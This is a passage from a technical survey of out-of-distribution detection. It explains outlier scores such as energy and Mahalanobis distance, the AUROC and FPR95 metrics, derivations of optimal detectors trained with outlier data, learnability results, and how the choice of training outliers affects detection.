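# Out-of-distribution detection with outlier training data

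## Out-of-distribution detection and the kinds of outlier data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a trained model cannot handle, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. A standard classifier cannot reject an input, because it always divides a total probability of one among its known classes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an example with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The network assigned a probability of 0.99 to one of its ten classes for an image from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It assigned 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, so its confidence barely distinguished the two images.

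Random noise can also produce high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the softmax function, which turns a network's raw class scores (its logits) into probabilities. Softmax uses exponentials, so a small difference between logits becomes a large difference between probabilities. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, identify the training task as another cause. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two, and an airplane may happen to have some of those features.

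The problem also occurs in text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) cites a summarisation model trained on BBC articles that often produced the line "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

### Which differences count

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the distribution that a system is meant to handle. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or outliers, come from some other distribution, and the system should reject them. The literature distinguishes two kinds of shift between these distributions. Semantic shift introduces new categories, as when a classifier of animals and vehicles is shown a house number. Covariate shift changes the appearance of the inputs but keeps the same categories. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) illustrates covariate shift with altered versions of ImageNet, a large collection of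 labelled photographs. One version adds synthetic corruptions, and another replaces photographs with stylised renderings.

Most work on detection aims at semantic shift alone. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because a dog classifier ought to recognise it anyway. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the same rule. But *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, notes that a medical classifier may need to reject anything that departs from its training data, including a change in appearance. The boundary between ID and OOD therefore depends on what the builders want the model to generalise to, and no statistical test for a difference between two datasets can determine it.

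Formal definitions differ as well. Hofmann and colleagues call an input OOD if its probability density under the ID distribution falls below a small threshold. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to whole distributions, and call a distribution OOD if nearly all of its mass lies where the ID distribution has almost none. The first definition would count a rare but legitimate ID input as OOD, while the second does not classify individual inputs.

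Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD inputs plainly differ from it. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) pair CIFAR-10 with SVHN as a far case and with CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other objects and animals, as a near one. They expect near cases to be harder to detect and more dangerous, and give the example of a diagnosis system that confidently classifies a disease absent from its training data as a known one.

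Papers define near-OOD and far-OOD data differently. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD data differ from the ID data only in category, while far-OOD data also differ in appearance. Zhang and colleagues sort the outliers for CIFAR by content. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sort its outliers by how well existing detectors perform, which makes the near-OOD data in their ImageNet benchmark harder to detect by construction.

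A few image collections recur throughout this work, often as ID data in one experiment and as outliers in another.

| Dataset | Contents | Common use |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes; 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing | ID data |
| CIFAR-100 | Same format and size, with 100 classes that do not overlap with CIFAR-10's | ID data, or near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 |
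| SVHN | 32×32 colour images of house numbers, in ten digit classes | Far-OOD data for CIFAR; sometimes ID data |
| ImageNet-1K | About 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | Large-scale ID data |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes | ID data for cheaper experiments |
| ImageNet-800 | The other 800 classes | Training outliers for ImageNet-200 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels | Near-OOD data for CIFAR; sometimes ID data |
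| ImageNet-22K | Photographs in about 22,000 classes | Broad set of training outliers |

Two datasets with different names can share content. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR. Bitterwolf and colleagues use CelebA, a set of face photographs, as outliers for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, which has "man" and "woman" among its classes.

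### Outlier scores and thresholds

A detector usually computes an outlier score $S(x)$ for the input $x$ and rejects the input if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Many papers reverse the sign, so that a high score marks an ID input, but in the formulas below a higher score means the input is more likely to be an outlier.

Three standard scores use only the classifier's logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each of its $K$ classes. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_k(x) = e^{f_k(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$.

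- Maximum softmax probability, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, gives the score $-\max_k p_k(x)$. An input is suspect if no class receives a high probability.
- Maximum logit gives $-\max_k f_k(x)$, the same idea without the conversion to probabilities.
- Energy gives $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which combines all the logits. It is low when at least one logit is large.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit as a detection score because softmax probabilities are misleading when many classes look alike. On ImageNet-1K, a classifier may split the probability for an ordinary photograph among several similar classes, and the low maximum then makes the photograph look like an outlier. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability perform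 almost equally well.

The argument for using energy instead of softmax probability is based on the identity $\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$. ID inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two terms on the right move in opposite directions and part of the signal cancels. For instance, adding 4 to every logit lowers the energy by 4 but leaves every softmax probability unchanged. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 photograph had an energy of −11.19 and the house number −7.11, while their softmax probabilities differed by only 0.01. *TriScore* (2026) still uses the energy formula but first subtracts from each logit its average over ID data, since some classes receive systematically larger logits than others.

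Two other scores use the network's features, the vector $z(x)$ that the last hidden layer passes to the classification layer. The Mahalanobis score, $\min_c (z(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x)-\mu_c)$, is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by the spread of the data. Here $\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the ID features. The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption on learned features in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* and rejected it at the 5% significance level. Their alternative, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data, scales every feature vector to length one and takes the distance from the input to its $k$-th nearest training example, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100.

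None of the five scores needs examples of outliers, which makes them easy to apply but also limits them. Li and colleagues argue that logit scores measure doubt about which ID label is right and feature scores measure how unusual the features are, but neither measures whether an input comes from another distribution. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes barely better than chance. ID inputs can also be mistaken for outliers, since ImageNet photographs that contain several objects produce high uncertainty even though they are ID. Examples of outliers can supply some of the information that ID data lack, provided that they resemble the outliers encountered later.

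### Four situations

How closely training outliers resemble the outliers a system will meet depends on what data its builders can get. In the most favourable case, they have samples of the same outliers the system will meet, and detection becomes ordinary classification between two known groups. This is rarely realistic. In autonomous driving, for example, Li and colleagues remark that the outliers differ each time. The case can also arise by accident in a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that the training and test outliers in the first version of OpenOOD had categories in common, which made the task trivial. Their revised version keeps the categories apart. In some applications, the training outliers are similar to the test outliers but don't share categories with them. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a skin-disease classifier whose developers trained it with outliers from other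 skin diseases, then tested it on diseases that were in neither the known classes nor the training outliers.

More often, developers do not know which outliers the model will receive, so they train on a broad surrogate set and hope it covers enough. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) popularized this approach. Its method, Outlier Exposure, trains a classifier to give uniform class probabilities on the surrogate set. The paper used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, as the outliers for CIFAR and SVHN; ImageNet-22K for larger photographs; and Wikipedia articles for text. A surrogate set like these is large and varied, but it may contain nothing like the outliers that appear in use.

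A small set of labelled anomalies has nearly the opposite problem, because the examples are relevant but few. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound. A factory can collect plenty of recordings of healthy machines, but faults are rare, so it has few recordings of them, and the next fault may sound different from all of these. Hofmann and colleagues also mention translation from a less widely spoken language, where a large and varied set of outlier text may not exist.

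The last source is an unlabelled pool that mixes ID and OOD inputs. Any classifier in use collects one with almost no extra effort, and Yang and colleagues note that such a pool matches the inputs the system receives much better than data gathered beforehand. However, nobody has marked which inputs are outliers. A detector trained to treat the whole pool as OOD would learn to reject ID inputs too, so the method has to estimate or filter out the ID part.

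The word "supervised" has two meanings here. Hofmann and colleagues call a detector supervised if it is trained with outliers, and they list the Mahalanobis score among the unsupervised methods. Li and colleagues describe the same score as based on "supervised models", meaning networks trained on the class labels of ID data. Below, a supervised detector is one trained with outliers, and an unsupervised detector is one built without any, even if its underlying classifier learned from class labels. All five scores above are therefore unsupervised. A model that uses only the class labels of ID data is called class-supervised.

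### Measuring a detector

Almost every comparison uses two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random ID input. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. The Mahalanobis score in the dog experiment reached 53.7%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the error rate on one group at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the other.

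Suppose twenty ID inputs have outlier scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Of twenty outliers, sixteen score 30 and the other four score 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5. There are 400 ways to pair an outlier with an ID input. The sixteen high-scoring outliers score higher than the ID input in all 320 of their pairs, and the other four do so in 2, 4, 6 and 8 of theirs. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 340 of the 400 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 85%.

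FPR95 depends on which group is treated as positive, even when the detector and the data stay the same. If the ID inputs are positive, the detector must accept 95% of them, or nineteen out of twenty. It then rejects only scores above 19 and accepts the four low-scoring outliers, so FPR95 is 4 out of 20, or 20%. If the outliers are positive, the detector must reject nineteen of them. The threshold must drop to 4.5, so the detector also rejects the sixteen ID inputs that score 5 or more, and FPR95 is 80%. By contrast, Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the positive group and reversing the sign of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged.

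Either outliers or ID inputs can be the positive class, and both conventions are common. Hendrycks and colleagues, in the work on Outlier Exposure, and Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as outliers. Bitterwolf, Liu, Sun, Li, Hofmann and their respective colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector misses. The second convention has a practical advantage because ID data alone are enough to set the threshold, whereas fixing the share of outliers caught requires a sample of outliers.

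Papers define FPR95 in two ways, and figures that use different definitions cannot be compared directly. For a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 9.5%, which is the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly rejected. Liu and colleagues report 8.53% for the same method on a different selection of test outliers, but their figure is the share of outliers wrongly accepted.

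## What a detector trained on outliers should compute

The most direct way to use training outliers is to train a binary classifier to distinguish them from ID data. As the amount of data grows, the output of a sufficiently flexible classifier converges to the probability that an input is ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that several other training objectives, including Outlier Exposure, converge either to the same probability or to a combination of it with the probabilities of the ID classes. We can therefore compare methods that look unrelated by comparing the scores they would produce with unlimited data.

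### The optimal binary classifier

Let $p(x|i)$ be the density of ID inputs at $x$ and $p(x|o)$ the density of training outliers. A share $p(i)$ of the training examples are ID and the remaining share $p(o) = 1 - p(i)$ are outliers. The classifier outputs a number $q(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is ID. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, an ID example contributes $-\log q(x)$ and an outlier contributes $-\log(1 - q(x))$, so the expected contribution of a single point $x$ is

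$$-p(x|i)\,p(i)\,\log q(x) \;-\; p(x|o)\,p(o)\,\log(1 - q(x)).$$

A flexible classifier can take a different value at every point, so the total loss is lowest when this expression is lowest at each $x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q(x)$ to zero gives $p(x|i)p(i)/q(x) = p(x|o)p(o)/(1-q(x))$, and solving for $q(x)$ gives

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(i)\,p(x|i)}{p(i)\,p(x|i) + p(o)\,p(x|o)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the best output at $x$ is $p(i|x)$, the probability that $x$ is ID. For instance, if the training data contain equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, and ID inputs are three times as dense as outliers at $x$, the best output is 0.75.

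Let $r(x) = p(x|i)/p(x|o)$ be the density ratio and $\lambda = p(o)/p(i)$ the number of outliers per ID example. Dividing the numerator and denominator by $p(x|o)\,p(i)$ gives $p(i|x) = r(x)/(r(x) + \lambda)$, which increases with $r(x)$. The classifier and the density ratio therefore rank all inputs the same way. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on this ranking, so they are the same for both scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of distributions only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

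The proportion of outliers in training therefore does not affect the optimal ranking. With ten outliers for every ID example, the output in the example above falls from 0.75 to 3/13, or about 0.23. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would now reject the input, but its place in the ranking stays the same. A developer can also get the same ranking by fitting one density model to the ID data and another to the outliers, then dividing the first model's output by the second's. The Likelihood Ratios method does this, using ID images with randomly altered pixels as the outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the binary classifier instead because it is easier to train.

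The density ratio is also the best score for detecting the outliers used in training. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no detector that rejects the same share of ID inputs catches more of those outliers than a threshold on the density ratio.

### Density as discrimination from noise

Some unsupervised detectors fit a density model to the ID data and reject inputs with low density. Although they use no outliers, ranking inputs by their exact density is the same as ranking them with an optimal classifier that separates ID images from uniform noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise has a density of 1 at every possible image, so $p(x|o) = 1$ and the density ratio reduces to $p(x|i)$.

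The link between the two tasks predates deep learning. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, treated finding high-density regions as a binary classification problem. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that many classic detectors, such as kernel density estimation, implicitly assume that anomalies are uniformly distributed.

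This helps explain why density is often a poor outlier score for images. A uniform-noise image almost always looks like television static, and a classifier can learn to separate cats from static without learning what separates cats from house numbers. Using CIFAR-10 as ID data, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a classifier trained against uniform noise with two density models: PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. All three separated CIFAR-10 from uniform noise perfectly. Across seven other sets of outliers, their average AUROCs were 45.9% for the classifier, 57.1% for PixelCNN++ and 58.0% for the autoencoder, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. Normalising flows, which are invertible networks that compute exact densities, have similar failures.

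The results on individual datasets also show how far trained models can be from the theoretical optimum. The autoencoder's and classifier's scores are equivalent in theory, but on house numbers the autoencoder had an AUROC of 21% and the classifier 71%, while on photographs of classrooms the autoencoder had 83% and the classifier 35%. The classifier's loss had dropped almost to zero within a few passes through the data, after which training gave it hardly any information about realistic images.

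In principle, a classifier trained against uniform noise converges to the right density ranking as the number of noise samples grows, but *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* notes that filling a high-dimensional input space would take a massive number of them. In its experiments, training did not need nearly as many outliers when they were natural images.

Another weakness of density is that it depends on how the inputs are encoded, whereas the ratio $p(x|i)/p(x|o)$ does not. For example, squaring every pixel value loses no information, but it multiplies the density of each image by a different factor and can change which of two images has the higher density. In the ratio, the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels.

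### Scores from classifiers that also use class labels

Most detectors also have to sort ID inputs into $K$ classes. Let $p(k|x,i)$ be the probability of class $k$ given that $x$ is ID, and let $m(x)$ be the highest of these probabilities. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive how the common training objectives combine $m(x)$ with $p(i|x)$. The resulting scores are high for ID inputs, so a detector rejects inputs with low scores.

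The simplest case is a classifier with a background class, which has one output for each ID class and one more for all training outliers. Cross-entropy is lowest when each output equals the true probability of its class. The background output therefore converges to $1 - p(i|x)$, and the output for ID class $k$ converges to $p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i)$. A developer can subtract the background output from one or take the largest of the ID outputs, which gives two different scores:

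$$s_1(x) = p(i|x), \qquad s_2(x) = p(i|x)\,m(x).$$

Energy training leads to $s_1$ by another route. Liu and colleagues also trained networks to give ID inputs low energy and training outliers high energy. Their loss has two margins, $m_{\text{in}}$ and a higher value $m_{\text{out}}$. It penalises ID examples with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$, in each case by the square of the difference. For an energy $E$ between the margins, the expected penalty at $x$ is

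$$p(i|x)\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1 - p(i|x))\,(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best energy, $E^*(x) = p(i|x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1 - p(i|x))\,m_{\text{out}}$, which is an average of the two margins weighted by the probability that the input is ID. With margins of −20 and −5, an input that is ID with probability 0.9 should have an energy of −18.5. This energy falls steadily as $p(i|x)$ rises, so it ranks inputs as $s_1$ does. The network can reach it by shifting all of an input's logits equally, which doesn't change the class predictions.

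Outlier Exposure has no separate output for outliers, only a target of $1/K$ for every class. At a point $x$, a share $p(i|x)$ of the examples are ID, and their labels follow $p(k|x,i)$. The rest are outliers with uniform labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average label, so the optimal prediction for class $k$ is

$$p^*(k|x) = p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + \frac{1 - p(i|x)}{K}.$$

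Outlier Exposure uses the largest class probability as its score, which becomes

$$s_3(x) = p(i|x)\left(m(x) - \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{1}{K}.$$

These scores can disagree even when every probability is exact. Suppose there are two classes. Input A is almost certainly ID, but its class is unclear. Input B is more likely than A to be an outlier, but if it is ID, its class is fairly clear.

| | $p(i\mid x)$ | $m(x)$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
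|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.595 |
| Input B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ rank A as more ID than B, while $s_3$ ranks B higher. With two classes, $m(x)$ cannot fall below 0.5, and $s_3$ uses only the amount above that minimum, which is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. Subtracting the minimum has less effect as the number of classes grows. If each input keeps the same $p(i|x)$ and $m(x)$, $s_3$ still ranks B higher with 11 classes but ranks A higher with 12 or more.

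Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where $s_3$ fails completely. A classifier has to identify which country issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. One side has a national design and the other is the same everywhere, so the best prediction for the common side is $1/K$ for every country. If the training outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure also teaches the classifier to predict $1/K$ for those. The common side and a poker chip then get the same score, even though they are easy to tell apart. A background class avoids this problem because, with 20 countries, $s_2$ would be about 0.05 for the common side and near zero for a poker chip.

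If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, $s_1$ is optimal. If they come from elsewhere, $p(i|x)$ may be misleading, and the class information in $s_2$ and $s_3$ can help because an unclear class is further evidence that the input is an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice when the type of test outlier is unknown, although the scores performed similarly in most of their experiments. They leave open whether $s_3$ is fundamentally better than $s_2$ in some situations.

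In more recent theoretical work, *AOE* (2026) argues that the uniform labels of Outlier Exposure suppress the differences between a model's class predictions too strongly. It replaces these labels with the model's own predictions on the outlier, softened by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1. For two classes with logits of 2 and 0, the original probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.73 and 0.27, and an infinite temperature makes them uniform. Under the paper's assumptions, the best temperature is finite, so the best labels keep some of the differences between classes.

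### What the optimal score does not guarantee

All of these derivations describe the minimum of the expected loss. A network trained on a finite sample may be far from that minimum, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Li and colleagues, for example, trained one network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and another with Outlier Exposure, using a set of small ImageNet photographs as outliers. Outlier Exposure reduced classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with covariate shift by more than 10%. The optimal prediction would not have this effect wherever $p(i|x)$ is above zero. Mixing in uniform probabilities makes the classifier less confident, but it adds the same amount to every class and so doesn't change which class is most probable. The loss of accuracy must therefore come from imperfect training or from images outside the range of the ID data.

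In regions where neither ID inputs nor training outliers occur, the formula for $p(i|x)$ becomes zero divided by zero. The network's output there doesn't affect the loss, so it depends on the architecture and the details of training. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend training outliers that cover the whole input space, which at least makes the score well defined everywhere. In practice, even a large collection of photographs leaves gaps. Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of their tests for semantic shift but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They think this is because MNIST looks very different from natural images.

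Even an exact density ratio can fail if the test outliers differ from the training outliers. Suppose each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training outliers follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The density ratio is then $e^{8-4x}$, which falls as $x$ increases. A detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs rejects everything above 1.645 and misses only about 0.9% of the training outliers.

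If the test outliers have a mean of 8, this detector is still optimal, since their density ratio also falls as $x$ increases. If they have a mean of −4, it accepts virtually all of them, although they are as far from the ID data as the training outliers were, on the other side. Training on outliers spread evenly between −10 and 10 would have prevented this failure. With equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, $p(i|x)$ at −4 would be about 0.003. Covering the whole range is easy in one dimension, but an image has thousands of dimensions, and uniform coverage there has the same problem as noise.

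Training outliers can thus be useful even if they barely overlap with the test outliers, as long as detecting either requires rejecting the same region. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (2023) keeps the ID distribution fixed, lets the training and test outliers follow different distributions, and studies how quickly the error on the test outliers can fall as the number of examples from each source grows. The relevant difference between the sources depends on their optimal detectors, not just on how similar the outliers look. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025) also reports that outliers can transfer even when they would seem unrelated in ordinary classification. It proposes an algorithm, with theoretical guarantees, for combining such outliers with examples of the target outliers.

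### When detection can be learned

An algorithm may be unable to learn the best score from examples, even when we know what that score is. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when algorithms that receive only ID examples can learn to detect OOD inputs. They call a detection problem learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that its class of rules allows as the number of examples grows. This convergence must hold at a common rate for every pair of ID and OOD distributions considered.

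In ordinary classification, such a guarantee holds for any distribution if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many points the rules can label in every possible way. Fang and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is not enough for OOD detection.

The first obstacle is overlap between ID and OOD data. Let $\alpha$ be the share of outliers among a detector's inputs. The detector's total error is $(1-\alpha)$ times its error on ID inputs plus $\alpha$ times its error on outliers, so it is linear in $\alpha$. An algorithm trained only on ID examples cannot determine $\alpha$, so it must use one rule for all values. Learning is therefore possible only if the lowest achievable error is also linear in $\alpha$, which Fang and colleagues call the linear condition. Overlap can violate this condition. In the extreme case where ID inputs and outliers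 have identical distributions, the best rule is to accept everything if $\alpha$ is below one half and to reject everything if it is above. The lowest error rises to one half and then falls again, and no single rule achieves it for every $\alpha$. Therefore, no algorithm can learn to detect outliers from every possible distribution.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when the distributions do not overlap. Detection is unlearnable for a class of rules with finite VC dimension if there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept and every input is rejected by at least one rule. For standard fully connected networks, detection with arbitrary non-overlapping distributions is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of the size used in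 CIFAR.

Their positive results assume limits on which distributions can occur. If there are only finitely many possible ID distributions and the input space is bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single rule is nearly optimal both on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), finds similar limits when performance is measured by AUROC instead of error rate. It also shows that detection by distance to the nearest training examples succeeds for far-OOD data in a bounded input space, provided that a minimum gap separates them from the ID data and the ID classes are learnable. The paper describes it as an open question whether near-OOD data, which may overlap with ID data, can be detected.

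Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. In their non-uniform version, the algorithm must still reach any desired accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution. The uniform version requires a single number that is enough for all distributions. They also consider only ID examples for training.

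| Assumption about the data | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions do not overlap | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| A gap of known size separates them | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of one group changes only gradually | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum size |
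| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Impossible in general in two or more dimensions | Impossible in general in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, the ID region is convex and the ID data have a density | Possible | Impossible in general in two or more dimensions |

If the gap has a known size $\tau$, the detector can accept every input within a distance $\tau$ of a training example. No outlier lies that close to an ID input, so the detector never accepts one, and it rejects a smaller share of ID inputs as training examples are added. For a convex ID region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, the similar method of accepting everything between the training examples can fail. If nearly all ID inputs lie on the edge of a circle, the polygon formed by any finite sample misses almost the whole edge, so the detector rejects nearly all ID inputs.

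Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension is enough if the class always contains a perfect rule. In their counterexample, each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one, and the class has a VC dimension of 1. After any finite number of ID examples, almost every number could still be the excluded one. A detector that accepts unseen numbers may accept every outlier, while one that rejects them may reject most future ID inputs. If the ID and OOD regions can be any two regions that do not overlap, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 25% if half of the inputs are outliers.

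The same gap appears in the theory of learning from positive examples alone, which *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) connects to OOD detection. A learner that may output any rule succeeds exactly when the finite intersections of the original rules form a class with finite VC dimension. For example, rules that accept everything on one side of a straight line in the plane have VC dimension 3, so examples from both sides are enough to learn them. But their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which have infinite VC dimension, so positive examples alone are not enough. The paper shows that a learner restricted to the original class needs a further condition, which is roughly that a short list of rules fits the examples without many of them accepting the same unsupported point.

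Training outliers help to the extent that they represent the test outliers. If both come from the same distribution, finite VC dimension is again sufficient for learning. Overlap then still limits any detector's accuracy, but it no longer prevents an algorithm from reaching that limit. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, a single outlier from the test distribution would reveal the excluded number. But if the training outliers come from elsewhere, the impossibility results still apply to everything they leave undetermined. For example, a training outlier at 0.3 doesn't help a detector whose test outliers all lie at 0.7.

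## Choosing and cleaning the outlier data

A supervised detector learns whatever separates its ID data from its training outliers, even if that difference does not help it detect new outliers later. Its builders therefore have to decide where to get the outliers, how varied and how similar to the ID data they should be, and how many to use. They also have to remove ID inputs from the outlier set and hold out some kinds of outlier for validation.

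### Source and breadth

In their work on Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues varied the outlier data while keeping the method the same. They report many of the results as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. AUPR is the average precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. They tested with one outlier for every five ID inputs, so guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

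Real data made better outliers than artificial data. When the outliers were ID images with added noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. The choice among realistic sources sometimes mattered little. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

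The variety of the outliers had a larger effect. Hendrycks and colleagues used 10 CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier and got an average AUPR of 78.5%. The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, after which more classes barely helped. In their main experiments, the average was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with 80 Million Tiny Images. Ten classes therefore gave more than half of that improvement, although the comparison is rough because the main experiments also used CIFAR-100 as a test set.

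Each added CIFAR-100 class also adds 500 training images, and these extra images may explain part of the gain from adding classes. But size alone is not enough, since using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved detection.

80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported racist and misogynistic labels and offensive images in it. Some later work uses a public subset called 300K Random Images, and other work uses Tiny ImageNet or parts of ImageNet.

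The withdrawal makes earlier and later results difficult to compare. Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUROC of 86.9% on house numbers for a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with Outlier Exposure on the original collection. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, report 91.8% for the same method and network design with the public subset. But they also trained on half as many ID images and for more passes through the data, so the difference cannot be attributed to the outliers.

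### Closeness to the ID data

Some tasks do not need training outliers that are close to the ID data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers and tested it on icons and emojis. At the threshold that caught 95% of the icons and emojis, the share of house numbers wrongly flagged fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. House numbers are so unlike most other images that a network can learn the difference from many kinds of outlier.

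Outlier Exposure improved near-OOD detection much less in some experiments. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC only from 75.4% to 75.7%. For a scene classifier tested on photographs of 69 unfamiliar scene categories, AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%. The gain was larger for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3%.

Training outliers that lie closer to the ID data may help with these cases. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator on CIFAR-100, with the added goals that its images resemble the ID images and that an ensemble of six classifiers disagree about their class. They then trained two networks with Outlier Exposure, using house numbers, CIFAR-10 or the generated images as outliers, and tested them on Tiny ImageNet.

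| Training outliers | AUROC, ResNet-50 | AUROC, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Generated near-OOD images | 84.4% | 85.6% |

The generated images gave the best result for both networks. They also helped with far-OOD inputs, raising the ResNet-50's AUROC on house numbers from 81.0% to 87.0%. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of closeness, because the outlier sets also differ in breadth. The generator learned from a hundred object classes, while the house numbers show only ten digits.

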